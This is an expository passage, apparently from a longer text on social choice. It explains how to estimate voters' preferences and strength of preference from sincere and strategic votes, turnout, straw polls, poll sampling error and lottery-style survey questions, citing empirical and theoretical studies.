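A few misaligned votes can still change many results. In the 2010 version's simulation, where everyone votes sincerely under the same rules, the DPJ, which won 35 of the 175 seats, gains 17 to 40, and the LDP, which won 131, loses 20 to 45. Treating every vote as sincere therefore gives roughly the right favourites for the electorate as a whole but understates support for candidates with little chance of winning.

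The method assumes that towns with similar demographics have similar preferences, whichever district they are in. If people in conservative districts are more conservative than their age, income and education would predict, the estimator may misclassify the difference as strategic voting.

### Testing sincere voting with linked votes

Kawai and Watanabe need this assumption because their data do not link different votes by the same person. Without it, we can never show from a single vote that the voter was insincere. Degan and Merlo (2007) prove this in *Do Voters Vote Sincerely?* for voters who choose the candidate closest to them on one or more policy scales. If we know the candidates' positions but not the voter's, there is always some position the voter could hold that makes the chosen candidate the closest.

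It takes at least two linked votes to contradict sincere voting, as when the voter in the earlier example chooses 0 over 0.4 in one vote and 1 over 0.6 in another. Degan and Merlo show that some combination of votes is inconsistent with sincere voting whenever there are more elections than policy scales. With two scales and two candidates per election, at most 7 of the 8 possible combinations are consistent for three elections, 11 of 16 for four, and 16 of 32 for five.

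They applied the test to survey respondents in seven American presidential elections between 1972 and 2000, using NOMINATE scores for the candidates' positions. On one scale, only 3.3% of respondents voted for president and the House of Representatives in ways that were inconsistent with sincere voting. Adding Senate elections raised the figure, but it stayed below 8%. With two scales and three elections, it was under 1% in every year. About 24% of respondents split their votes between the parties. Nearly all of these votes were also consistent with sincere voting, although many researchers had read them as evidence of strategic voting.

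This is weaker support for sincere voting than it sounds. With two elections and one scale, the test can rule out only one of the four possible combinations of votes. Many losing candidates had no score because they had never served in Congress, and Degan and Merlo counted a respondent as consistent if any plausible position for the unscored candidate fitted the respondent's votes. They also considered only the two main parties, which leaves out voters who abandoned a third candidate. They warn that they did not test sincere voting against strategic voting, and the title of the published version, *Do voters vote ideologically?* (2009), describes the question better.

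### How people vote after seeing a poll

In an experiment, researchers can assign utilities and control what voters know, so they don't have to infer either. For *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019) recruited 520 people online and recorded more than 14,000 decisions. In each round, the participant saw three candidates and a rough poll, then voted once. Most participants earned 10 cents if their assigned favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice won and nothing if their third choice won. Voting for the second choice could be advantageous only when the favourite was last in the poll, and voting for the third never was.

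The researchers compared several decision models. To see how they differ, consider a voter who values five candidates at 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, when the poll gives them 25, 70, 20, 100 and 80 votes:

| Model | How the voter chooses | Vote in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Votes for the favourite | First choice |
| Pragmatist | Picks the best of the k leaders in the poll | Fourth choice if k = 2, first if k = 4 |
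| Calculus of voting | Uses the pivotal-vote formula, with tie chances calculated from the poll | Second choice if the voter imagines 8 voters, fourth if 10,000 |
| Local dominance | Picks the best candidate who could still win if the poll is slightly wrong, or the favourite if only the leader could | First choice if each score may be off by 1% of the voters, second if by 8% |
| Local dominance with leader bias | The same, except that the voter backs the leader if only the leader could win | Fourth choice if 1%, second if 8% |
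| Attainability-utility | Weighs each candidate's utility against their standing in the poll | First, second or fourth choice, depending on the weights |

The attainability-utility model multiplies u^α by A^(2−α), where u is the voter's utility for a candidate and A is the candidate's attainability, which rises with their share of the poll. A voter with α = 2 always votes for their favourite candidate, and one with α = 0 always votes for the poll leader. Fairstein and colleagues fitted each model to nine tenths of each person's decisions and used it to predict the rest. They also tested the models on two older sets of experiments.

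The attainability-utility model had the lowest error in all four datasets, although in one its lead over a simpler version of itself was not statistically significant. Local dominance with leader bias came second. The calculus of voting, which uses the rule that Kawai and Watanabe assume for strategic voters, did much worse.

Even the best model did badly when the poll reversed the participant's order of preference, which is the hardest case and the one where a researcher most needs a correction. In the largest new dataset, it was wrong 40% of the time in this case, compared with 67% for random guessing. When the participant's favourite led the poll, it was wrong about 11% of the time.

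The calculus of voting did badly partly because people tend to back the leader. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that in one set of experiments about half of the participants often voted for their second choice when it led the poll, even though their favourite was not last. About 40% compromised only when their favourite was last, and 10% to 15% always voted for their favourite. In the pivotal-vote formula, voters have little reason to desert a favourite who is still in contention, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that many people who voted for the leader liked the leader best.

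Some participants also voted for their third choice, particularly when it led and their favourite trailed. So even the weak conclusion that people never vote for their worst option will be wrong for some voters.

When the researchers raised the payment for the second choice, people voted for it more often. The willingness to abandon a favourite therefore reflects the gap in utility, which should help in measuring strength of preference. However, we would need many decisions from each person to separate this from a general taste for backing leaders. The stakes were a few cents and the candidates were coloured bars, so voters with real loyalties may be slower to compromise.

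### What staying at home can mean

Suppose that only two candidates can win. Let b be the difference in the voter's utility between them, c the cost of voting, and p how much the voter thinks a single vote matters. The voter turns out if p|b| > c, that is, if |b| is greater than the effective cost c/p.

Under this rule, turnout contains information about strength of preference. Let the 100 voters choose between A and B, each with an effective cost of 0.2. If the 55 value B at 0.9, their gap is 0.1 and they stay at home. The 45 have a gap of 1, so they vote, and B wins by 45 to 0. If the 55 value B at 0.1, everyone votes and A wins by 55 to 45. The candidate with the higher welfare wins in both cases, even though the voters' rankings are the same. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan proved in 2015 that voluntary voting elects the candidate with the higher welfare in large elections if costs are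 unrelated to preferences.

In practice the two are often related. If the 45 have to queue for hours and the 55 do not, A can win even when the 55 hardly care. People may also abstain because they think their vote makes no difference or would rather leave the decision to people who know more. Others dislike every candidate, and some models treat this as the reason for abstaining. *Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias* (Berry, Cox and Haile, 2026) instead treats abstention as a sign that the voter's preference between the candidates is too weak to justify the effort of voting. The two interpretations imply different utilities. Someone who values both candidates at 0.9 would vote under the first interpretation and abstain under the second.

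People also vote out of duty or habit, which can make c negative, so they turn out however small the gap is. Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, argue that many people vote for reasons unrelated to the chance of deciding the result, and that their votes overwhelm those of people who weigh that chance. Turnout would then be weak evidence of how much most voters care.

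### Recovering the preferences of non-voters

A researcher who sees only that someone stayed at home cannot tell a weak preference from a high cost. Kawai, Toyama and Watanabe (2019), in *Voter Turnout and Preference Aggregation*, show that turnout and the margin of victory together can separate them. A shopper who buys nothing goes without the product, but a non-voter still gets one of the candidates. Only the difference between the candidates therefore matters, and a vote for A gains exactly what a vote for B loses:

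Value of voting for A = pb − c

Value of voting for B = −pb − c

The two sum to −2c, and the first minus the second is 2pb. We can therefore work out the cost from turnout and the preference from the margin.

Suppose 40% of a county's eligible voters choose the Republican, 24% choose the Democrat and 36% stay at home. Assume their utility gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone has the same effective cost. The only values that fit are an average gap of 0.23 in favour of the Republican and an effective cost of 0.48. About 59% of eligible voters then prefer the Republican, compared with 62.5% of those who voted. The non-voters are split almost evenly, with 53% preferring the Republican, because they come from the middle of the distribution.

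Kawai and colleagues fitted a fuller version to results from 2,909 counties in the 2004 American presidential election. Age, income and education could affect preferences, the cost of voting and the sense that a vote matters, while race and religion could affect only preferences and cost. People with high voting costs could therefore have different preferences from people with low costs, which many earlier models had ruled out by assumption.

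Kawai, Toyama and Watanabe estimate that turnout was 55.7% among people who preferred the Democrats and 64.5% among those who preferred the Republicans. Turnout was higher among people with stronger preferences. Among those who leaned Democratic, it was 36.5% when the preference gap between the parties was less than half a standard deviation and 70.3% when the gap was between 2 and 2.5 standard deviations. If everyone had voted, the Democrats' share of the two-party vote in the forty states studied would have risen from 48.2% to 51.9%, which implies that about 57% of non-voters preferred them. The Democrats would also have won the presidency, a conclusion that remains in the 2021 published version.

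The simulation holds the campaigns fixed, although parties would presumably campaign differently if everyone had to vote. Kawai and colleagues also suggest that a Democratic victory would have produced more total utility. That conclusion depends on assuming that the unexplained part of people's preferences has the same spread for everyone, which in effect sets the calibration constants.

Berry and colleagues relax another restriction of the 2004 model, which gives people in the same county with the same characteristics the same cost of voting. In reality, one may work night shifts and another may live next to the polling station. Berry and colleagues let such people differ in both cost and preference, and let the two be correlated. They used turnout records for every registered voter in contested elections to the House of Representatives in 2016, 2018 and 2020, together with precinct vote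 shares. As in the 2004 study, people with high voting costs tended to prefer the Democrats. This correlation held even among people with the same recorded characteristics, so weighting voters by age, race and income to resemble the whole electorate would not fully correct for abstention.

None of these data can separate the cost of voting from the belief that a vote matters. Someone who finds voting twice as costly as a neighbour does, but thinks a vote matters twice as much, will make the same decision about whether to vote. Berry and colleagues therefore estimate only the effective cost, and note that p could also stand for political engagement or for how intensely a person feels. If two groups appear to have the same preferences but turn out at different rates, the group that votes more may care more, but its estimated cost of voting will be lower.

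## Running and reading a straw poll

A straw poll, a non-binding vote or survey held before the real decision, can supply much of what ballots leave out. Organisers can ask for a full ranking when the ballot allows only one choice, ask the same people the same question twice to measure noise, and reach people who will not vote. Respondents may also answer more sincerely than they vote, because a poll doesn't elect anyone. But people who expect others to act on the result may still misreport their preferences, and a few hundred respondents may not be representative of an electorate of millions.

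A committee can poll all its members, which removes sampling error, but each answer may influence how the others vote. In a large electorate a single answer has little influence, and the main difficulty is inferring the views of people who weren't in the sample.

### Polling a committee that is about to vote

For a committee, a club or a board, the procedure is short:

1. Ask every member to rank all the options. If ten of 100 members don't answer and the rest split 48 to 42, the missing ten could reverse the result.
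2. Collect the answers in writing and all at once. In a show of hands, people who hesitate can see what their colleagues do first.
3. Tell members beforehand who will see the answers and what the chair will do with them.
4. If members agree, put the same code on each person's straw ranking and final ballot, so that a researcher can compare the two without knowing names.

Robert's Rules of Order, a manual of meeting procedure that many American societies follow, does not allow motions to take a straw poll. In *Straw Polls*, Rodriguez (2002) argues that a community that values its members' preferences ought to reflect on them before making a final decision, and that a straw poll is a more realistic way to do so than formal deliberation.

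How the chair plans to use the results affects how honestly members answer. Suppose the 100 voters hold a straw poll, and the chair will recommend the option with the highest Borda score. The 55 then have the same reason to rank C above B as they would in a binding Borda vote. If the chair will only show members the rankings, this reason is weaker, although members may still want to sway one another.

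After the vote, the organiser can compare each member's ranking with their ballot. A member who ranked C first and then voted for B either voted strategically or changed their mind, and a follow-up question may show which. If all the members saw the same poll result, a researcher can reasonably guess which ties they thought likely, and from that estimate roughly how much a strategic voter must have valued their second choice.

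### Sampling a large electorate

For a town or a country, the organiser needs a random sample:

1. Start from a list of everyone entitled to vote, such as the electoral register, and draw names at random.
2. Spend money on reaching the people drawn, with repeated calls or visits, before spending it on more names.
3. Ask for a ranking of the options, the person's last vote, their age and education, and how likely they are to vote, along with a question about strength of preference.
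4. Keep the people who do not expect to vote. Pollsters who want to forecast an election remove them, but their utilities are part of social welfare.
5. Decide before the fieldwork whether to publish the result, and when.

If a share p of the electorate prefers A and the sample contains n people, the standard error of the sample's share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of random samples, the sample's share is within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. With p = 0.5 and n = 400, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the margin of error is 4.9 points either way. If the electorate is split like the 100 voters, a typical poll of 400 would find 220 people for A, or 55%, with a range from 50.1% to 59.9%. This is just enough to show that A leads B. Every point A gains is one B loses, so the margin on A's 10-point lead is twice as large, at 9.8 points.

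Halving the margin from 4.9 to 2.5 points takes a sample of 1,600 people instead of 400. A group of 100 young people within the sample of 400 has a margin of 9.8 points, which is too wide for most comparisons between groups. The size of the electorate hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. A random sample of 400 has the same margin in a city of 400,000 as in a country of 40 million, but in a club of 1,000 members the margin shrinks to 3.8 points.

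### Why real polls miss by more

The margin-of-error formula assumes that everyone drawn answers, answers truthfully, and belongs to the population of interest. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of American state-level campaigns between 1998 and 2014 with the results. The root-mean-square error in a candidate's share was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the reported margins implied. Polls of the same election also tended to err in the same direction, by about 2 points on average, and averaging many polls does not remove this shared error.

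More recent polls have had the same trouble. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research found that national polls in the last two weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign missed the lead by 4.5 points on average, the largest error in 40 years, and state polls missed it by 5.1 points. Polls understated Donald Trump's support again in 2024, though by less. Luxen (2020), in *Polls and Elections*, recounts that polls on the eve of Britain's 2016 referendum predicted 51% for remaining in the European Union, but 52% voted to leave, an error of 3 points on each side's share.

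If random sampling explains half of a 3.5-point error, the other sources of error contribute about 3 points, because independent errors combine through their squares. A poll of 400 respondents would then have a total error of roughly √(2.5² + 3²), or 3.9 points, and a 95% range of about 7.7 points either way, compared with 4.9 from sampling error alone. Increasing the sample to 10,000 would only narrow the range to about 6 points either way. An organiser who can afford more interviews would usually do better to pursue the people who didn't answer the first time.

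Polling error caused by differences in turnout matters less to someone estimating utilities, because a poll can describe the preferences of the whole adult population correctly and still miss the election result. Walsh, Dolfin and DiNardo argue that pre-election presidential polls are closer to forecasting models than to random samples, since a pollster has to guess who will turn out. They acknowledge that pollsters may instead be trying to measure current opinion, which is a difficulty for their analysis. Errors caused by people who refuse to answer or hide their views would distort utility estimates as well as election forecasts.

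The error also limits what a poll can reveal about strategic voting. If the Japanese estimates described earlier are typical, at least 95% of voters choose their favourite. Comparing 400 people's stated favourites with the official count could not reliably detect the few per cent who do not. To detect them, a researcher would need to link each person's poll answer to their vote, which is possible in a committee but usually not in a public election.

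### Reweighting a lopsided sample

Suppose half the electorate is under 50, but a poll of 400 reaches 100 people under 50 and 300 older ones. Of the younger respondents, 70% prefer A, compared with 50% of the older ones. The raw figure for A is 55%. To correct it, the pollster gives each group its share of the electorate:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%

This is the same as counting each younger respondent twice and each older one two thirds of a time. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A sample with weights w is only as precise as one with (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²) equally weighted respondents, which here is 300, so the margin of error rises from 4.9 to 5.7 points. If the poll had reached only ten people under 50, each would count twenty times, and the result would depend heavily on who those ten happened to be.

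Reweighting works if, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose that 55% of every age group prefers A and the rest prefer B, but 2% of A's supporters answer the poll and 2.5% of B's do. For every 1,000 people the pollster approaches, 11 supporters of A and about 11.3 supporters of B will answer, so A appears to have 49%. Weighting by age doesn't help, because every age group has the same bias. A larger sample reduces random error but not this bias. Weighting by past votes helps if those votes are related to both willingness to answer and current preferences, but people often misremember how they voted, or claim to have backed the winner.

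The official count may be the best available benchmark for the poll. It gives the shares of A and B supporters among voters without sampling error, while the poll adds information that the count lacks, such as how much A's voters value B. Suppose a poll of 400 people who voted finds 240 for A and 160 for B, and A's supporters put B at 0.2 on average. Using the poll alone, welfare per 100 voters is 60 for A and 0.2 × 60 + 40 = 52 for B. If the official count was 55 to 45, the corrected figures are 55 for A and 0.2 × 55 + 45 = 56 for B, so B is now slightly better.

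Such a narrow result needs its own margin of error. If answers about B have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 240 of them has a margin of about 0.04. The true average could be between 0.16 and 0.24, and B is better only if it is above 0.18. The calculation also assumes that respondents and nonrespondents among A's supporters like B equally.

### Respondents who want to influence a policy

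The errors discussed so far come from who answers, but respondents may also lie. *Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) models a policymaker who polls constituents before choosing a policy. Each constituent has some private evidence about the state of the world, but their ideologies differ, so some would want a higher or lower policy than the policymaker even if everyone agreed on the facts. They might therefore misreport their evidence to move the policy toward the one they prefer.

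A simple case shows why the size of the poll matters. Suppose that a mayor wants to spend a share of a fund on flood defences equal to the share of homes at risk, and considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Each respondent knows whether their own home is at risk. If k out of n say yes, the mayor's best estimate is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

One false yes therefore raises spending by δ = 1/(n + 2). Now consider a resident with a safe home who wants spending to be higher than the mayor does by an amount b, and whose loss is the squared distance from the level they want. If the others are honest and the mayor believes everyone, lying changes the resident's expected loss by

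δ² − 2bδ

The resident gains from lying only if δ, the amount a false yes would raise spending, is less than 2b. If b is 0.05, the resident answers honestly in a poll of up to eight people, where a false yes would raise spending by at least 0.1 and overshoot what the resident wants. In a poll of 98 people, it would raise spending by only 0.01, so the resident lies. With 400 respondents, anyone whose b is above about 0.0012 would lie.

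Morgan and Stocken prove that full honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest, when the sample is small and ideologies are fairly similar. Above some sample size, it no longer is. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani explain in *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (2008) that respondents in large polls can sort themselves into centrists, who answer truthfully, and extremists, who give the answer that suits their ideology whatever their evidence. As the poll grows, the centrists' share shrinks towards zero but their number keeps rising, so the policymaker can still learn the truth in the limit. This requires enough constituents on both sides of the policymaker. A policymaker whose views are far from most constituents' cannot learn everything, however many people answer.

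The ordinary poll estimate and its margin of error are both wrong in such a poll, so Morgan and Stocken construct estimators that allow for the strategic answers. The idea is easiest to see when the size of each group is known. Suppose that 30% of respondents would say yes regardless, 20% would say no regardless, and 50% are honest. If 55% of a sample of 400 say yes, 25 points of that must come from honest respondents, so

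Corrected share = (55 − 30)/50 = 50%

The correction doubles any error in the raw share, so the margin of error is about 9.8 points instead of 4.9. The corrected share is also sensitive to the group sizes. If 25% always said yes and 55% were honest, the same poll would imply a share of about 55%. The answers alone don't show who was honest, so the group sizes have to come from a model of the respondents' incentives.

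Morgan and Stocken also find that with only two possible policies, a poll may convey no credible information, while a binding referendum would always convey some.

Poll respondents may misreport their preferences when candidates will act on the results. Bernhardt and colleagues describe a 2005 model by Adam Meirowitz in which respondents report their ideal points and two candidates then choose platforms. Honest reporting is almost never an equilibrium in this model. For example, a right-of-centre respondent gains by claiming to be further right, which pulls both platforms to the right. If respondents can say only which party they prefer, the poll conveys some information, but some people will name a party they don't intend to vote for. Anyone estimating utilities from reported positions should therefore expect exaggeration when respondents think candidates will respond to the poll.

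### Committees that poll before they vote

The person who appoints a committee may want to forbid straw polls if members can use them to coordinate. In *Should Straw Polls be Banned?*, Ali and Bohren (2018) study a dean who asks a committee whether to hire a candidate. Each member has some evidence about whether the candidate is good. All the members have the same utilities, but they mind a bad hire less than the dean does. With three members, for instance, they would hire on two favourable reports, while the dean would want three.

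If members can hold a straw poll, they pool their evidence and then vote as a bloc for the decision they prefer. The dean can prevent this by banning straw polls, but the ban gains the dean nothing if the dean uses a threshold rule, which hires the candidate whenever enough members vote yes, and the members settle on the voting equilibrium that suits them best. The proof has two steps. First, for any committee and rule, the dean could get the same result from a committee of the same size or smaller in which each member votes according to their own evidence. Second, under a threshold rule, members vote this way only if the threshold is the one they would choose themselves, so they reach the same decisions as they would after a straw poll.

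Banning the straw poll can help if either assumption fails. In one example, each member's evidence is right 70% of the time, and the dean demands unanimity and can choose which equilibrium the members play. Without a straw poll, members with unfavourable evidence vote yes about 6.5% of the time, and the dean's expected loss is 0.079, compared with 0.087 for the best committee that holds a straw poll. In another example, one member has a veto. Without a straw poll, that member votes no on unfavourable evidence, because they cannot tell whether one or both of the others have favourable evidence. If the committee held a straw poll, they would learn when both do, and would then agree to hire.

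Ali and Bohren conclude that a dean shouldn't ban a committee's straw polls, even when a ban is possible. But they assume that the committee members have identical preferences and differ only in what they know, so their result doesn't show how well straw polls measure preferences.

Peter Coughlan proved in 2000 that when everybody knows that members' preferences conflict, and honest reports would leave them disagreeing, members cannot all be expected to report their evidence honestly and then vote sincerely. Le Quement and Marcin (2017), in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, tested this with students in committees of three. Each committee had to guess whether a hidden jar was mostly red or mostly blue. Each student drew one ball privately, announced a colour and then voted. "Red" students earned 160 points if the committee correctly guessed red and 40 if it correctly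 guessed blue, while "blue" students had the reverse payoffs. Every student earned 10 points for a wrong guess.

Students whose type was in the minority were usually truthful, and the majority gave their announcements about as much weight as those of its own members, although theory predicts that minority students have no reason to be informative and that the majority will ignore them. Minority students who drew an unfavourable ball lied 22% of the time, compared with 15% for majority students in mixed committees and 10% for students in committees of one type. Almost nobody lied about a favourable ball. Of all the students, 82% were consistently truthful, and the other 18% consistently lied when their ball was unfavourable.

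These rates suggest that a minority member's announcement in a divided committee's straw poll is true about 99% of the time when it goes against their known interest and about 82% of the time when it supports that interest. The stakes were small, however, and lying increased slightly over the twenty rounds, so experienced committees with more to lose may be less honest.

Other experiments have also found more honesty than theory predicts. Le Quement and Marcin report that Goeree and Yariv found very high rates of truth-telling when members could chat freely and didn't know one another's preferences. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six made a jury-like decision, some after a straw vote. When members had the same interests, about 5% of straw votes were lies. The voting rule may also affect honesty. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* considers members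 who each have a personal cost or benefit from how they vote. Under majority rule, each can leave an unpleasant vote to the others. The paper predicts that requiring unanimity spreads the responsibility equally and makes honest communication easier, and a laboratory test supported this.

These experiments all measure honesty about evidence. When a group has both conflicting preferences and scattered evidence, it's better to ask about preferences and evidence separately. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) proposes a mechanism that collects voters' preferences, their evidence and their predictions of what others will say. Voters who support the proposal whatever the facts gain nothing by exaggerating their evidence, because the mechanism already counts them as having favourable evidence. In a very large electorate, honesty is an equilibrium that no coalition of voters would want to leave.

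### Polls that the voters will read

In an election where voting takes effort, respondents may lie about their preferences to influence who turns out. Burke and Taylor, in *What's in a Poll?* (2008), study a poll and an election with the same voters. If the electorate is small and voting takes almost no effort, honest answers are an equilibrium. An honest poll can then raise welfare, because people who learn that they are in the minority save themselves the effort of voting. If the electorate is large or voting takes considerable effort, there is no honest equilibrium.

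Luxen's model explains why people would lie to a poll in a large election between two candidates. Nobody knows which candidate has the majority, and voting is more of a burden for some people than for others. If a truthful poll shows that A is ahead, a vote for B is more likely than a vote for A to create or break a tie, because it narrows the gap. B's supporters therefore turn out at a higher rate, which is known as the underdog effect. An A supporter can exploit this by telling the poll they prefer B, which makes other A supporters more likely to vote and B's supporters less likely. Since everybody has such a motive, a poll of strategic respondents conveys no information in equilibrium, and people vote as if there had been no poll.

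Luxen also considers respondents who always tell the truth. If they make up more than half of the sample, the poll is informative. Well over half of the students in Le Quement and Marcin's committees were truthful, so real polls probably convey some information, although those students were reporting the colour of a ball, not a preference.

An informative poll then distorts the vote shares. Suppose that 55% of the electorate prefer A to B, as among the 100 voters, and that after reading the poll 40% of A's supporters vote and 46% of B's do. A's share of the vote is 22/(22 + 20.7), or 51.5%. In Luxen's model the majority's candidate still almost certainly wins a large election, but the votes understate that candidate's support. If everybody had the same cost of voting, as in an earlier model by Goeree and Großer, B's supporters would turn out at a high enough rate to close the whole gap, and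 each candidate would be equally likely to win.

Evidence for the underdog effect is mixed. In *What makes voters turn out*, Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2016) found that people in a laboratory were more likely to vote when they expected their side to lead. If voters behave this way, A's supporters gain by overstating A's lead, and the poll is biased in the opposite direction. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed people polls that indicated either a close or a one-sided race before the 2010 US governor elections. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but not whether they voted. Researchers should therefore not apply a standard correction for published polls without evidence of which way voters reacted.

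*Strategic poll responses when elections create mandates* (Chilton 1998) considers elections in which a large victory moves government policy towards the winner's platform. Centrists who see one candidate far ahead in a poll may therefore abstain to keep the margin down. Voters foresee this and all answer the poll strategically, so centrists cannot rely on it and it does not affect the vote.

Polls look more useful when voters share a goal and are uncertain only about the facts. In *Elections with Opinion Polls* (Gomberg and Hoshino, 2025), voters want the better of two options to win, but learning which is better takes effort. When a poll shows a close race, they see that their vote may matter and study the options harder. If the electorate is large and the options seem about equally good beforehand, the better one wins more often with a poll than without one. *Informational roles of pre-election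 polls* also finds that when some voters are unsure of the facts, there is an equilibrium in which everyone answers the poll honestly and votes, although the candidate who leads the poll may lose the election.

This benefit can mislead someone who reads the votes afterwards. In Gomberg and Hoshino's model, the vote in a large election with a poll approaches 50–50 even though everyone wants the same outcome. A researcher who took that result as a measure of preferences would wrongly conclude that the electorate was evenly divided.

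A poll can make turnout misleading too. The method for recovering non-voters' preferences from turnout and the margin of victory assumes that similar people on both sides think their votes matter equally. If a poll persuades B's supporters that their votes matter more, their turnout will rise and the method will overestimate how much they care about the result.

The simplest precaution is to keep the poll's result private until the vote is over. Telling respondents this in advance also removes their motive to mislead other voters. Luxen cites a survey of 133 countries in which 60% banned the publication of polls for a period before an election, such as two days in France, though early and postal voters may have seen a poll before the ban starts. An association that wants to publish can instead send the result to a random half of its members and compare how the two halves vote, as long as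 members don't pass it on to the other half. The poll can't have influenced the half who didn't see it, and the difference between the halves shows how much seeing the result changed the others' votes.

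## Asking a few questions about strength of preference

A straw poll that collects only rankings has the same limitation as the ballots, because neither measures b, the average value that the 55 put on B. B is the better option if b is above 0.18, so the organiser needs only a rough estimate of b, which A's supporters can supply by answering one question each.

### A lottery with a random chance

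The question uses the lotteries with which von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility:

1. Pick a person at random from those who rank the options A, B, C.
2. Draw a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and draw a new one for each respondent.
3. Ask whether the person would rather have B for certain or a lottery that gives A with chance t and C otherwise. If t is 0.37, the lottery offers 37 chances in 100 of A.
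4. Work out the share of respondents who choose B. This share is the estimate of b.

With A worth 1 and C worth 0, a voter who values B at u chooses B whenever t is below u. Since t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability u. Averaging over the n people who might be asked gives

Expected share choosing B = (u_1(B) + u_2(B) + … + u_n(B)) / n = b

If someone prefers B to a 37% chance of A, we learn from that one answer only that they value B at more than 0.37. The average of the answers is informative because the chances vary.

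Offering everyone a lottery with the same 18% chance of A could mislead the organiser. Suppose that 70% of A's supporters value B at 0.1 and 30% value it at 0.6, so that b is 0.25 and B is the better option. The 70% would choose the lottery, and the organiser could easily conclude that A was better. With random chances, the expected share choosing B is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25%, which equals b.

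In a large electorate split like the 100 voters, suppose the organiser asks 100 of A's supporters the question and 40 choose B. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 0.05, so b is probably between 0.30 and 0.50, which would give B the higher welfare. Twenty answers with the same share would have been just enough to show this. If b were 0.1, it would take about 50 answers to show that A is better. If b were 0.2, it would take nearly 1,900 to show that B is better, but B's welfare would then be 56 against A's 55, so a wrong choice would lose little welfare.

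Asking people to state the value of B as a number would take fewer respondents. If their values had a standard deviation of 0.2, 17 exact answers would be as precise as 100 choices between B and a lottery. But yes-or-no answers are easier to give, and Lau and Scarlett (2026) prove in *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes* that such answers are enough to estimate an average efficiently when the thresholds are random and can depend on earlier answers. For example, if an organiser has good reason to think that nobody among the 55% values B above 0.5, drawing t between 0 and 0.5 and halving the resulting share cuts the standard error in the earlier example from 0.05 to 0.02.

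The same idea works for a whole ballot. Each voter receives a random cutoff and marks every option they value above it. The expected number of marks for an option is then its total utility. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 voting rule of this kind by Bhaskar and colleagues. When the electorate is very large, the rule almost certainly comes close to the best possible welfare.

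### What lottery answers mix in

The share choosing B also reflects how people feel about risk. Suppose every respondent would accept a quarter of a prize for certain rather than toss a coin for all of it. This behaviour fits lottery utilities that are the square roots of the underlying strengths of preference, because a quarter of the prize then has a lottery utility of 0.5. In that case, a share of 0.40 choosing B corresponds to a strength of 0.4², or 0.16. That is below 0.18, so A would be the better option. Respondents would have to be very cautious for this to happen, but sampling error could not reverse the result at all.

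Someone who agrees with Harsanyi that attitudes to risk can legitimately count can leave the 0.40 as it is. To remove their effect, a researcher could ask the same respondents about lotteries over money and adjust for the caution they show, assuming they are equally cautious about politics.

In many experiments, people also treat small chances as larger than they are, and large chances that fall short of certainty as smaller. If voters treat a 15% chance of A as if it were 20%, those who value B at 0.2 will take the lottery whenever its chance is above 15%, and the estimate of b will be 0.15. Similarly, voters who treat a 90% chance as 80% and value B at 0.8 will appear to value it at 0.9. Low values of b therefore look too low and high ones too high. The first error is more serious in this example because it occurs close to 0.18.

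An organiser can test whether the offer of a certain outcome affects voters' answers by splitting the sample in two. One half chooses between B for certain and an 80% chance of A. The other half chooses between a 25% chance of B and a 20% chance of A. C is the outcome if a lottery is lost. The second question divides both chances by four, so anyone who meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions would answer both in the same way. In experiments with money, many people take the certain option in the first form and the riskier one in the second. If the two halves of the sample differ a lot, the organiser should not treat the shares as precise utilities.

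Careless answers pull the estimate towards one half. Suppose that b is 0.1 but a quarter of respondents answer at random. The share choosing B is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.20, which overstates b. The organiser can correct this with a check question that offers B for certain or C for certain. Nobody who ranks B above C should choose C, so if 12.5% do, about 25% are answering at random. Adjusting for them gives (0.20 − 0.125)/0.75, or 0.10.

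Neither correction accounts for people who always choose the lottery to make the organiser think B is nearly worthless. People have a reason to do this in any straw poll that will influence the decision.

### "Strongly" or "slightly"

Most surveys avoid lotteries and ask whether people prefer A to B strongly or slightly. The question is quick and needs no arithmetic, but it doesn't define where "slightly" ends. Suppose 60% of A's supporters answer "slightly" and 40% "strongly". If the first group values B at 0.9 on average and the second at 0.5, b is 0.74. If the averages are 0.25 and 0.05, b is 0.17 and A is better. The usual practice of scoring the answers 1 and 2 amounts to a guess about these averages.

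Ordinary approval ballots have the same weakness, because each voter sets their own cutoff. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) also point out that a count of approvals cannot show whether an option's opponents barely disapprove of it or form a cohesive minority that ranks it near the bottom.

A remedy is to ask part of the sample both questions. If 50 people who say "slightly" and 50 who say "strongly" also answer the lottery question, the share choosing B in each group estimates how strong a preference that word indicates in that electorate. The organiser can then ask everyone else only the quick question.

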